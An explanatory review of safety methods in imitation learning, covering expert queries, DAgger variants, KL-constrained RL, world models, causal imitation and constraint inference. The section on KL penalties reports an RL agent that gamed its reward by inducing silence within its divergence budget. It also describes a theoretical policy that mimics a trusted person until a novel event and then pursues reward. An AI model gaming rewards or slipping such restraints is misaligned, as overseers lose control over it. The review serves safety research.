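Cohen and colleagues illustrate the learner with a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. Each recommendation consists of four yes-or-no choices, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. For each client and each choice, the agent says yes with a fixed probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. This gives 3¹², or 531,441, possible models of the agent. A client quits if the recommendations become more than 100 times as likely under some other pattern as under the one the client wants.

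With α at 10⁻¹⁴, the researchers ran the simulation 20 times for 32,768 steps each. The learner made about 487 queries per run, give or take 53, and no client quit. The queries equaled about 4% of the roughly 12,300 recommendations per run. As a share of all steps they were lower, at 1.5%, because on most steps no client needed a restaurant.

One run shows how cautious the rule is. After 1,000 steps, nearly all the posterior weight for the second client was on a single pattern, which gave a certain combination of choices a probability of 0.222. But a few models with tiny weights were still on the shortlist, and the learner used 0.111 because one of them gave the combination that lower probability.

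The theorems do not imply so few queries. If all the models start with equal weight, s is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, while the sum of cubes over 32,768 steps can't exceed 32,768. The example also satisfies the main assumption by design, since the agent's true policy is one of the 531,441.

### When the shortlist leaves out the real expert

For a real operator, that assumption is the hardest to satisfy. If no model in the collection matches the operator exactly, the shortlist can't contain the true policy, and its members may agree on an action the operator would never take. Cohen and colleagues think a close approximation might be enough, but they don't prove it.

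The designer also has to set α well below w without knowing w. If α is too large, the second theorem gives no guarantee, and if it is far too small, the shortlist fills up with implausible models and the learner keeps asking the expert. Cohen and colleagues have no general method for estimating w, but they suggest starting with a period in which the expert takes every action. If many models predict badly during this period, the true policy's weight rises quickly, and the theorems can be applied with the weight at the end as the new prior. The initial period helps less if the models differ only in situations that never came up.

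Computing the posterior exactly is infeasible for a rich collection, such as all programs that could describe an operator, so any practical version must approximate it.

Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study a learner that can consult a mentor and whose payoff in each round is its chance of avoiding an irreparable mistake. They prove that, in general, any algorithm either keeps asking for help at a constant rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an algorithm could learn in an ordinary setting without catastrophes, both the rate of asking and the shortfall against the mentor can go to zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends the approach to learners that also have to earn a reward. Its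 algorithm mostly follows a default method and asks for help in unfamiliar situations. The share of steps on which it asks goes to zero, provided that what the learner knows about one situation carries over to similar ones.

### Labels for the learner's own mistakes

DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), the best-known practical method, departs from passive learning much more explicitly. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) first train a policy on the expert's runs. The learner then takes control, and the expert says what they would have done in each situation it reaches. The algorithm adds these answers to the data, trains a new policy on everything collected so far, and repeats the process. At the end, it keeps the policy that does best on validation data.

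This puts the learner's own mistakes into the training data, along with the right response to each. The guarantee accordingly starts from an error rate ε measured in the situations the learner reaches. Over T steps, the learner's extra cost is at most

uTε,

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. For the parcel sorter, u is 1, so the limit grows only in proportion to T. On the line where a wrong switch leads to a siding with no exit, u can be as large as T, and the quadratic growth is back.

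DAgger therefore helps when the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) object in *How to Guide Your Learner* that the expert often can't do this in risky environments, where one wrong action can do lasting damage. It is also harder to keep ε small over the learner's situations than over the expert's, because one policy has to handle both the usual route and all the situations that earlier policies reached by mistake.

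Ross and colleagues report that DAgger did better than earlier methods at steering in the racing game Super Tux Kart, with a human expert, and at playing Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert. A crash in either game is harmless, but a forklift would have to make its mistakes in the warehouse before the operator could label them. The algorithm can let the expert choose the action at randomly selected moments, which reduces the number of mistakes but doesn't direct the expert's help to the dangerous moments.

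The labels may also be poor. In *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zhang and Cho (2016) point out that people can't drive well without feeling the results of their actions, and that labelling every moment of someone else's driving is exhausting.

### Deciding when to hand back control

SafeDAgger, Zhang and Cho's version of DAgger, adds a second network that predicts whether the learner's steering will differ from the expert's by more than a threshold. If so, the expert takes over; otherwise, the learner drives. SafeDAgger trains only on labels from the moments when the expert took over, so it needs far fewer labels. In a car-racing simulator, it made fewer queries than DAgger, and its policy drove more laps without crashing and with less damage to the car.

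In this method too, the learner acts during training, but only where the second network predicts that it will agree with the expert. That prediction can be wrong. Even a correct prediction can miss a danger, because the researchers measured agreement by steering angle alone. The learner could therefore be allowed to drive straight into an obstacle if the expert would also have kept the wheel straight, but while braking hard. The expert in the experiments was a program with full access to the simulator's state, so human fatigue and delay did not affect the results.

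*EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) adds a test that is closer to the shortlist. It trains several networks on the same data and uses the variance of their proposed actions to measure uncertainty. The learner may act only if this variance is below one threshold and the networks' average action is within another threshold of the expert's.

They compared the two conditions on a simulated pendulum, setting the thresholds so that the learner could act in an equally large region under each. Under the doubt rule, the learner acted only near its training data. The comparison with the expert's action also let it act in scattered, often dangerous places where the two agreed by coincidence, so a single matching prediction there was weak evidence about the next step.

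In the HalfCheetah running task, with five networks, the doubt rule gave a better learner for the same loss of performance during training. The combined system of learner and expert scored higher with both rules than with either alone.

EnsembleDAgger mainly makes training safer. The expert still has to be involved at every step, either taking the action or supplying one for comparison. The learner acts during training so that it drifts slightly from the expert's path and collects useful labels.

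The doubt rule also assumes that unfamiliar situations are the risky ones. Menda and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails where an expert regularly has to pass close to danger. For example, a blind crossing that the forklift uses fifty times a day will be familiar to all the networks but may still be the most dangerous place in the building.

In some other designs, the human decides when to take over, which Liu and colleagues consider unreliable because people vary so much. Cohen and colleagues describe a modification of SafeDAgger by other researchers in which the expert, once called, stays in control until the predicted error falls below a second, lower threshold. This requires more queries in total but interrupts the expert less often, which may suit a human better.

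Liu and colleagues themselves propose switching according to how much the learner's action would cost. In their method, AdapMen, the expert intervenes if that cost exceeds a threshold p. For H steps, their bound on the learner's shortfall is

pH + δεH²,

where ε is the learner's error rate on the stored corrections and δ is the share of steps on which the expert intervenes. If p is zero, the bound treats the expert as being in control throughout and matches the one for behavioural cloning. Raising p tolerates more small mistakes but can shrink the quadratic term a great deal. Liu and colleagues report near-expert performance in a driving simulator and Atari games with less expert involvement than earlier methods. But the rule needs an estimate of what a mistake will cost, and an expert's log may not contain one.

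### Keeping a reward-seeking agent close to a predictor

A learned predictor of human behaviour can also restrain a different system. Developers of language models commonly train a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to train it to earn a reward, penalising it for moving too far from the original predictor. They add the penalty because the reward is imperfect and the highest-scoring behaviour may be bad. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this restraint becomes unreliable if the agent is capable enough and the predictor is a Bayesian model of a trusted person.

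The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measured in nats. It is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the agent's probability to the predictor's, averaged over the agent's own behaviour. An agent that always takes an action to which the predictor assigns probability 0.01 incurs a penalty of −ln 0.01, or 4.6 nats.

Suppose the operator never enters the pedestrian lane, but the predictor gives it a probability of 0.01. On the operator's own actions, the predictor's log loss is only 0.01. An agent that enters the lane once in 100 opportunities matches the predictor exactly, so it incurs no penalty, yet its divergence from the operator is infinite. Training on the operator's actions keeps the predictor's loss low when the operator is acting, but does not guarantee the same for an agent that seeks out the predictor's mistakes.

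The problem is worst in new situations. Cohen and colleagues consider a predictor that includes every computable policy and gives more prior weight to those with shorter programs. For each policy, it also includes a twin that behaves identically until some unprecedented event occurs, then pursues the reward as effectively as possible. The twin's program is longer by a fixed number of bits. If that number were ten, the twin's prior weight would be at least 1/1,024 of the original's. Past data cannot distinguish the two policies, because the event has never happened.

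When the event does occur, the agent can behave like the twin. Switching uses about 6.9 nats, and continuing uses almost none, because the predictor then assigns higher and higher probability to the new behaviour. The total doesn't grow with the length of the task. It depends mainly on how short a program can describe the event and the goal, and the goal of maximizing a sum of rewards has a very short description. More training data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that haven't happened yet, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

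The researchers tested part of this argument with Mixtral, an open language model. An agent played a teacher in a conversation and earned more reward the more positive the student's replies sounded. Mixtral played the student and was also the predictor that the agent had to stay close to. They gave the agent a fixed divergence budget of either 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. A silent student counted as neutral, which earned the agent half the maximum reward, and short empty turns let it collect that reward many times. The agent used much of its budget near the start to establish the silence, and little to continue it. With 10 nats, it did the same less consistently. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the silences were at least as frequent, although the average divergence per word was lower.

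A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always choose a behaviour that the predictor gives a probability of one in 22,026. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers in the training data would keep answering a student with silence, so the agent had probably moved further from human behaviour than its divergence from the predictor suggested. When the researchers had another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compare transcripts, it rated the original predictor's teaching above the 20-nat agent's in 88.7% of cases.

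The experiment was small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the researchers discarded because the agent had learned too little. It also left a step of the argument untested, because although silence is a simple behaviour, the simplicity of maximizing reward isn't what led the agent to it. Mixtral is also only loosely comparable to an ideal Bayesian predictor. The results do show that an agent can exploit a simple behaviour that a predictor has failed to rule out.

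The proposed remedy is to replace the ordinary predictor with the cautious one from 2022, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any model on a shortlist of plausible ones. This changes the principle from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do". Suppose one model gives the pedestrian lane a probability of 0.02 and another gives it 0. Their equal average is 0.01, so an agent can choose that lane with certainty while diverging from the average by 4.6 nats. The minimum is 0, so no finite limit on divergence from the cautious predictor allows the action. As long as the true policy is on the shortlist, the minimum is never higher than the trusted person's own probability, so an agent within a given limit of the cautious predictor is also within that limit of the person.

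Sometimes no action fits the budget, and the agent has to ask for help. The rule may also forbid good but unfamiliar ways of reaching a goal. In a LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter argued that people can judge results far outside the range of their own behaviour, and might reward a cure for malaria that involved steps they would never have taken. Another doubted that the reward would be any easier to extrapolate than normal behaviour. Cohen and colleagues accept that their rule could limit superhuman performance.

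They had no practical way to compute the cautious predictor, so they could not test the remedy. An ensemble of networks might approximate the shortlist, but where a catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to recommend one without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant explanations of the expert's behaviour. Ten networks trained on the same warehouse log could easily agree on a wrong prediction.

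## What an expert's actions can reveal about how the world works

When nothing in a log contradicts a wrong prediction, watching the operator for longer sometimes helps. But no amount of watching will help if the operator never takes the action that would show that the prediction is wrong.

### Two goods lifts

Two warehouses each have a goods lift that runs between two floors and has a green button and a red one. In both, green always takes the lift to the other floor. Red does nothing in the first warehouse, and in the second it moves the lift seven times in ten. The operator presses a button only to move the lift, and always presses green.

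For a given starting situation, the probability of a log is a product over its steps. Each step contributes the probability that the operator chose the action and the probability that the world responded as it did:

P(log) = Π π(aₜ | sₜ) · T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ).

Here, s is the situation, a is the action, π is the operator's policy and T is the world's response. The two warehouses differ only in T for the red button, and that term does not appear in the product, so every log is equally probable in both. A learner that starts with a probability of 50% for each warehouse will still be at 50% after seeing a million presses.

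The operator's preference for green doesn't help. A learner that knows what the operator wants can infer that red is no better than green, but that would be true whatever the red button did, because green never fails.

A slip would be more informative. If the operator presses red by accident and the lift moves, the learner can rule out the first warehouse. If the lift doesn't move, the odds on the first warehouse rise by a factor of 3.3. An operator who slips on average once in 1,000 presses has a 63% chance of slipping at least once in the first 1,000, and one who slips less often would teach the learner less. The learner could also use knowledge from elsewhere, such as the lift's manual or logs from other lifts of the same make.

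### Models that predict observations but ignore the action

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) distinguishes forward dynamics models, which predict the results of an action, from inverse dynamics models, which infer the action behind an observed change. A world model needs forward dynamics that also hold for actions the operator would not take, so predicting each of the operator's presses and what happens after it is not enough.

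A forward model of the lift would take a floor and a button and predict the next floor. But the log pairs each floor with only one button, so the model can predict "the other floor" whichever button it receives and still have zero error on the log. In the first warehouse, that model will be wrong every time someone presses red.

Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, describe this failure in general terms. The log shows how situations follow one another under the operator's policy π:

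T^π(s′ | s) = ∫ T(s′ | s, a) π(a | s) da.

The integral averages the world's response over the actions that the operator tends to choose, so the left-hand side no longer depends on a particular action. A model that receives both s and a can fit the data by learning T^π(s′ | s) and ignoring a. If the world is deterministic and the operator always takes the same action in the same situation, such a model can achieve zero error. But when two actions would have different results, the model is wrong about at least one of them, because it makes the same prediction for both.

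The failure can also be partial. Where the operator's actions vary, a model that ignores them makes larger errors, so training pushes it to take them into account. This effect is weak where the operator nearly always does the same thing.

Nam and colleagues looked for this pattern by holding the situation fixed, replacing the recorded action with others from a set of nine, and measuring how much the model's internal representation changed. In each of four simulated environments, the representation changed less in regions where the expert's goal tightly constrained its behaviour. In Push-T, for example, the agent has to push a T-shaped block into place, so it nearly always moves towards the block when it is far away. A small change doesn't prove that a prediction is wrong, but we would expect this association if the model partly ignores the action.

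Their benchmark then tests whether models can be used to reach new goals under the same physics as the original tasks. Each position, angle and action stays within the range found in the training data, but their combinations are rare in that data. A planner uses the model to compare possible sequences of actions and carries out the best one. The table gives the planner's success rates with two models that learn from images and one that receives the true positions and angles.

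| Task | LeWorldModel | Sensorimotor World Model | Transformer given the true state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T (training task) | 85% | 85% | 93% |
| Avoid-T (move around the block) | 27% | 85% | 100% |
| Stack-T (push the block to a new pose) | 46% | 32% | 71% |
| Insert-Peg (training task) | 27% | 70% | 74% |
| Avoid-Peg (move without touching the peg) | 28% | 74% | 92% |
| Extract-Peg (pull the peg out) | 6% | 24% | 17% |

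LeWorldModel did well at pushing the block but badly at avoiding it, although avoiding it takes only ordinary movement. The Sensorimotor World Model has a similar design but did not have this problem. Its training includes inverse dynamics, so it has to represent enough about each change to recover the action that caused it. It still did much worse on the two new tasks that involved contact.

Success also fell for the model that received the true state, so poor vision can't be the whole explanation. That model's one-step prediction error was 476 times as large on Stack-T as on Push-T, though the error on Push-T was tiny. Part of the fall in success may simply reflect harder tasks, which the comparison can't rule out because it includes no model trained on them.

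Nam and colleagues propose a remedy that would not require data on every combination. Suppose a situation and an action are described by ten features, each with ten possible values, which makes ten billion combinations. If the next value of one feature depends on only two of the ten, the model needs to learn just 100 combinations to predict it. A model that has learned all these local rules correctly can handle new overall combinations, provided the new task uses only local combinations covered in training. It also has to detect when the rules change, as they do between free movement and contact.

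They present this as one sufficient condition and don't claim that expert data alone would reveal the local rules. It wouldn't help with the lifts, where the missing combination of floor and red button is itself local.

### Agents that can pursue many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, and that an observer can recover that model from the agent's choices alone.

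Their agent receives a goal and the history so far, then chooses an action. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching a certain floor and then pressing a certain button, or a choice between several sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. This bounds the agent's regret, or how far it falls short of the best possible agent.

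The theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state and does not act randomly. The environment must have finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed rules, and every state must be reachable from every other. This last condition rules out accidents that can't be undone, such as a train entering a siding with no exit.

Suppose an observer wants to know how often the red button moves the lift in the second warehouse. The observer offers the agent a choice of two goals. Both require the agent to press red on the ground floor ten times, returning the lift there whenever it moves. The agent achieves the first goal if red moves the lift at most r times, and the second if red moves it more than r times. Each goal also requires a different first action, so that action shows which goal the agent has chosen.

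When r is 6, the second goal has a 65% chance of success and is the better choice. When r is 7, its chance falls to 38%, and the first goal is better. The observer sees the agent switch at 7 and estimates 7/10. In the first warehouse, the agent would choose the first goal even when r is 0, so the estimate would be 0.

A less reliable agent blurs the switching point. If its chance of success may be up to 40% below the best, it could still choose the second goal when r is 7 and switch only at 8. Longer sequences compensate for this. If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ is the estimate, Richens and colleagues show that

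|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For a button that works 70% of the time, with δ at 0.1, the error is at most 0.097 at a depth of 51 and 0.048 at a depth of 201. The bound is much less informative for rare events. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, the error at a depth of 201 can be as large as 0.0033, more than three times the probability itself, so the agent could be this competent without having learned that the transition exists.

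The depth of an agent's goals matters because an agent with only immediate goals needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can't derive a useful bound on the transition probabilities from even a perfect agent of this kind.

They also tested a version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's condition, but the recovered model still became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. The agents had learned from the results of random actions, though, so their training data lacked the gaps an expert's log would have.

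*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act randomly. The condition on δ is stricter, requiring it to be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin between the two goals would always have at least half the best chance of success, and we could learn nothing from its choices. The new bound is also looser. For the 70% button at a depth of 201, with δ at 0.1, it is 0.074 instead of 0.048.

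The extension covers agents that see only part of the state, or even none of it, because the goals refer to the true state and an agent can achieve one without being able to tell. The agent needs the relevant knowledge only for its first move. After that, it can act at random, because the goals have no deadline and the right situation will eventually come up. Cifuentes notes that the result fails if the goals refer only to what the agent observes, and that a penalty for taking too long might also make it fail.

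He also shows that a narrower range of goals is enough for agents that don't act randomly and have δ below one half. The goals only need to offer a choice between two sequences, such as a run of successes with the red button or a run of failures.

### Why watching one expert falls short

This is consistent with the example of the lifts, because the theorem requires a competence that a learner with only the operator's log can't have in both warehouses. The learner has the same evidence in both, so it will treat the observer's choice in the same way. Suppose that r is 3. In the first warehouse, the first goal is certain to succeed and the second is impossible. In the second warehouse, the first goal has a 1% chance of success and the second has a 99% chance. Whichever goal the learner always chooses, it will almost certainly fail in one of the warehouses.

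A clone of an operator who has only one goal is even further from meeting the conditions. Its policy doesn't take a goal as input, so the observer can't offer it a choice. One goal is not enough to determine how the environment works, which Richens and colleagues compare to inverse reinforcement learning, where one environment is not enough to determine the reward fully.

The operator may know exactly how often red works. The observer could learn this to roughly the nearest tenth by asking ten of the either-or questions, with r running from 0 to 9, but could not learn it by watching a lifetime of ordinary shifts.

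A log that covers many goals and records the operator's goal each time would come closer. A clone trained on it might satisfy the theorem, but a low log loss on the recorded goals wouldn't show that it could handle others. Text is an unusually varied log of this kind. Zhu points out that it describes actions, the reasons for them, and their consequences, so a language model that predicts the next word can learn about policies, forward dynamics, and inverse dynamics from the same training.

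### Experts who know something the learner doesn't

The operator stopped at the blind crossing seven times in ten. Now suppose the operator stopped exactly when a colleague who could see the lane radioed that someone was in it, and that the learner has a camera but can't hear the radio.

The learner still gets its best log loss by giving "stop" a probability of 0.7. If it samples its actions from its predictions, it will drive on three times in ten, whether or not anyone is there. Since someone is in the lane at 70% of crossings, the forklift will drive towards a person at 21% of crossings, which the operator never did. Always stopping would be safe, but a learner that predicted "stop" with certainty would have infinite log loss, because the operator sometimes drove on.

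Another source of information might help where a longer log wouldn't. Suppose a sensor turns on a lamp whenever someone enters the lane, and the colleague calls only when the lamp is on. If the learner's camera shows the lamp, the learner can predict every stop, and copying the operator will be safe.

Causal imitation learning determines when visible information is sufficient in this way. It starts from a causal diagram, which has an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly influences. In the crossing without a lamp, a person in the lane influences both the operator's action and the outcome. Nothing the learner can see there separates these two influences, but a lamp would.

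*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) uses the sequential π-backdoor criterion, a general condition that Kumor and colleagues published in 2021. For each action that affects the outcome, the learner needs a set of visible variables that blocks every connection between the action and the outcome except the action's own effect. The criterion assumes that later actions follow the learner's rule. It determines from the diagram whether imitation is possible and which variables the learner should use.

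The criterion sometimes excludes information that predicts the expert's actions well. Tagor and colleagues give the example of a robot ant in a maze. The expert can observe which way the ant is facing, while the learner instead has a compass that is affected by the wind. During training, an eastward gust might make an easterly reading coincide with a right turn. A learner that picks up this association will steer into walls when the wind changes. The criterion excludes the compass and keeps the ant's position, joint angles and velocities.

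Applying the criterion exactly to a task of 1,000 steps would require analysing a diagram with thousands of variables. Tagor and colleagues assume that hidden influences reach back only a limited number of steps and that the causal structure is the same throughout the task. They solve the problem for a short window of steps, then move that window along the task. In their tests, windows of one to ten steps worked best.

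When the wind changed after training, ordinary behavioural cloning never reached the goal in either of two ant mazes. The causal version, which left out the compass, succeeded in 78% of runs in the medium maze and 40% in the large one, compared with 88% and 56% for the expert. With a simulated humanoid in a medium maze, it succeeded in only 10% of runs, compared with 34% for the expert and 5% for ordinary cloning. Errors still compounded over a long run even with the right variables.

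Two new methods, Causal SQIL and Causal IQ-Learn, did better on most of the tasks, and Causal IQ-Learn reached 59% in the large ant maze. But with both methods the learner has to act to collect its own experience, so they lack the safety of learning only by watching.

The comparison under unchanged conditions is more worrying for anyone deciding on handover. Tagor and colleagues plot training results for three methods. In these results, the causal and ordinary versions earned similar rewards while the wind still behaved as it had for the expert, and the ordinary versions sometimes did better because the compass was useful. The learners were already in control when they earned these rewards, so even a closed-loop trial under these conditions would have missed the problem.

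The causal approach also needs someone to supply the causal diagram. In the ant maze, the learner can't see the ant's orientation, so the full condition for imitation doesn't hold. Leaving out the compass still worked because the remaining variables were informative enough for a good approximation.

### Copied confidence

Language models can have the same problem when they learn from people who knew things that aren't in the transcript. Suppose an employee answers questions about data limits while looking at each customer's account, which the transcripts don't include. The limit is 10 GB for 60% of customers and 50 GB for the rest. The employee always gives the right figure without asking which plan the customer has.

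A clone with the best possible log loss will answer "10 GB" 60% of the time and "50 GB" 40% of the time, as confidently as the employee did. Its answers will be wrong for 48% of customers. Always answering "10 GB" would be wrong for only 40%, and asking about the plan would avoid most of the remaining errors.

*Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, an Alignment Forum post from the time of GPT-3, explains why. The clone's probability for an answer is an average over the accounts that the employee might have been looking at:

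P(answer | chat) = Σ P(account | chat) · P(answer | chat, account).

Sampling from this average is equivalent to guessing the account and then answering as if it were on the screen. The probabilities are accurate predictions of what the employee would say, as log loss encourages. But the answer itself is miscalibrated, because it expresses the confidence of an employee who could see the account, and the clone can't. The clone also doesn't signal that anything is missing.

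The same argument applies when the clone and the demonstrator have the same information but differ in skill. A clone that is worse than the demonstrator at mental arithmetic will use a calculator too rarely. A clone that knows more than the demonstrator may ask for information it doesn't need and ignore the answer. The post attributes some of GPT-2 and GPT-3's invented facts to this mechanism, but it offers only an argument, without an experiment that separates this mechanism from other causes.

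Reinforcement learning could help, because misplaced confidence earns less reward. But the usual penalty for moving away from the original predictor discourages useful changes, such as asking "Which plan are you on?", as much as harmful changes of the same size.

A learner that queries the expert only when its shortlisted models disagree wouldn't detect the problem either, because the models could all predict the same 60% and 40% probabilities. Asking wouldn't improve those predictions, but the employee could check the account and give this customer the right answer.

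## Inferring the constraints an expert respects

A behavioural clone can stay out of the pedestrian lane, as the operator did, without having learned a rule against entering it. Inverse constraint learning aims to infer such a rule by comparing what the operator did with what someone with the same goal but no such rule would have done.

### Avoiding a lane without having a rule

The clone is as unlikely to enter the lane as it is to enter an empty aisle that the operator had no reason to use, and its policy doesn't have to distinguish the two.

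SCOPIL, the method in *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2025), aims for safety by keeping the learner's behaviour within a set divergence of the expert's while it pursues a task reward. It never estimates a cost or a rule. If the learner visits costly situations only as often as the expert does, it should incur about the same cost. Papadopoulos and Vouros acknowledge that even a small divergence can lead to a high cost. The divergence also doesn't distinguish the pedestrian lane from the empty aisle. If the operator always takes the main aisle, moving 1% of the learner's probability to the pedestrian lane produces the same divergence as moving it to the empty aisle.

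An explicit constraint would separate the lane from the aisle. A designer could also combine the constraint with a new goal, such as delivery to a different bay, and let a planner find a route the operator never drove.

### The missing shortcut

Suppose the pedestrian lane is the quickest way to the loading bay, and an operator who was allowed to use it would do so on 90% of trips. The operator makes ten trips and never uses it. If each trip is an independent choice, the probability of this is 0.1¹⁰, or 10⁻¹⁰, without a prohibition and 1 with one. A learner that initially gave the prohibition a probability of 1% should now favour it by about 100 million to one.

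If an operator free to use the lane would do so on only 1% of trips, because it is usually slower, the probability of ten trips without it is 0.99¹⁰, or 0.90. Observing those ten trips raises the learner's belief in a prohibition from 1% to 1.1%. It would take nearly 2,300 such trips to provide as much evidence as the ten trips in the first case.

The difference lies entirely in how tempting the shortcut was, which the learner has to work out from the operator's goal.

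Scobee and Sastry's *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* applies this reasoning to problems with a small number of discrete states and a known reward. In models of this kind, an expert under a set of constraints C chooses a run τ with probability

P(τ | C) = exp(r(τ)) / Z(C)

if τ obeys C, and 0 otherwise. Here r(τ) is the run's total reward, and Z(C) is the sum of exp(r) over all the runs that C allows. The learner looks for the constraints that make the recorded runs most probable.

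Forbidding the tempting lane removes nine-tenths of Z. Each recorded trip becomes ten times as probable, and the ten together become 10¹⁰ times as probable. Forbidding the slow lane makes the ten trips only 1.11 times as probable. Forbidding anything else the operator didn't do would also make them more probable, so maximum likelihood alone would prohibit everything outside the log. These methods therefore also have to keep the set of constraints small. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, note that finding the best set among all combinations is intractable, although greedy searches are a workable substitute.

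### Several tasks, one rule

A learner that sees only one task can't infer the constraints in much of the warehouse. If every recorded trip goes to the loading bay, the learner can't tell whether the operator avoids aisle 7 because of a rule or because it leads elsewhere. A log of trips to the workshop through aisle 7 would show that no rule forbids using it.

Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-Task Demonstrations*, use several tasks that share a constraint. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, write the method as two linked problems. Let J(π, f) be the expected total of f over a run under policy π. Task k has a known reward rₖ and an expert policy πₖᴱ. The inner problem finds the best policy for each task under the current guess at the constraint, ĉ:

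πₖ = argmax J(π, rₖ), subject to J(π, ĉ) ≤ δ.

The outer problem then updates the guess:

ĉ = argmax (1/K) Σₖ [J(πₖ, c) − J(πₖᴱ, c)].

The first search is over policies π, and the second is over constraint functions c, which assign high values to forbidden states. K is the number of tasks and δ is a small allowance. The full version of the outer problem also averages over the learner's policies from earlier rounds.

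In the first round there is no constraint, so the learner drives through the pedestrian lane whenever that is quickest. The outer step then looks for the function that penalizes the learner as much as possible and the operator as little as possible, which puts a high penalty on the lane. In the second round, the learner avoids the lane but may cut through the battery-charging area. If the operator never did that, the next update penalizes it too. The method is slow because each round trains a complete policy for every task by reinforcement learning. It also lets the learner try forbidden routes, so it requires a simulator to keep people safe.

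### Safe sets when nobody knows the goals

A record of ordinary driving rarely shows whether the driver wanted to save fuel or get home early. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents CoCoRL, which infers safety constraints without requiring knowledge of such goals. It starts from several demonstrated policies that are all safe, whatever their goals were.

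CoCoRL describes each policy by its average totals of certain features, such as minutes of speeding and minutes of tailgating, and assumes that each constraint limits a weighted sum of these totals. Suppose one driver averages two minutes of speeding per trip and no tailgating, while another averages four minutes of tailgating and no speeding. If both are within every limit, so is someone who drives like the first on half their trips and like the second on the other half, averaging one minute and two. The safe set contains every policy π whose feature totals f(π) are a mixture of this kind:

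f(π) = Σ λᵢ f(πᵢ), with λᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ λᵢ = 1,

where π₁, π₂ and so on are the demonstrated policies. A standard algorithm then looks inside this set for the policy that does best at the new task.

Lindner and colleagues prove that every policy in the set satisfies the true constraints, even if the demonstrators were bad at their own tasks. They also prove that no larger set is guaranteed to be safe without further assumptions. If the demonstrators were close to optimal and their goals varied enough, the best policy in the set eventually becomes as good as the best safe policy overall.

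The guarantee concerns averages, so a policy within the limit can still speed badly on a particular trip. It also needs accurate feature totals. With estimated totals, the probability that a policy in the set exceeds some limit by more than ε is below δ if the number of recorded runs of each demonstrated policy is greater than

d ln(nk/δ) / (2ε²(1 − γ)).

Here d is the number of features, n the number of constraints and k the number of demonstrated policies. Each step counts γ times as much as the one before. With ten features, three constraints, 200 policies, a γ of 0.9 and a δ of 0.05, the formula requires about 47,000 runs of each policy to keep any excess below 1% of the highest possible cost. Keeping it below 10% requires about 470 runs of each.

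Inferring a reward instead of a constraint can fail even with perfect data. Suppose a site allows forklifts to use a shortcut on at most 30% of trips, and the best permitted policy uses it on exactly 30%. A reward function can make this mixture optimal only by making the two routes equally good, but then using the shortcut every time is optimal too. Lindner and colleagues prove a general version of this result. In their experiments on 100 randomly generated sets of 10-by-10 grids, where the constraints limited visits to certain cells, none of the methods that inferred a reward learned safe policies, while CoCoRL consistently did.

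They also tested CoCoRL at a simulated road junction, using synthetic demonstrations. In one test the demonstrators only turned left or right, and the learner then had to go straight. In another, the other drivers changed from very defensive to very aggressive. CoCoRL stayed safe throughout, and with about 200 demonstrations it also scored well on its tasks. When the planner couldn't find any policy inside the safe set, the car fell back on a default controller that stopped before the junction and received no reward. Methods that inferred a reward usually avoided crashes but did not keep to speed limits or safe distances.

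An idealized imitator kept perfect copies of the demonstrated policies and chose the best one for each new task. It beat CoCoRL when nothing changed, but it did much worse at going straight on and became unsafe among the aggressive drivers. The same actions led to different amounts of tailgating and crashing in the new traffic, whereas CoCoRL limited tailgating and crashing directly.

### States from which failure is unavoidable

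Most learned constraints use raw states, such as position and speed, which affects what they mean. Qadri and colleagues give the example of a person driving through a forest without hitting any trees. We might expect the learner to infer where the trees are.

If the car is heading straight for a tree at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 10 metres to stop. When it is 6 metres away and can no longer steer around the tree, a crash is unavoidable, even though the car hasn't hit anything yet. A driver who never crashes is never in that state, so the learner marks it as forbidden, along with the tree itself.

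Control engineers call the states where failure has already happened the failure set. Its backward reachable tube is the larger set of states from which no choice of controls can guarantee avoiding failure. Qadri and colleagues show why the learner infers the tube rather than the failure set.

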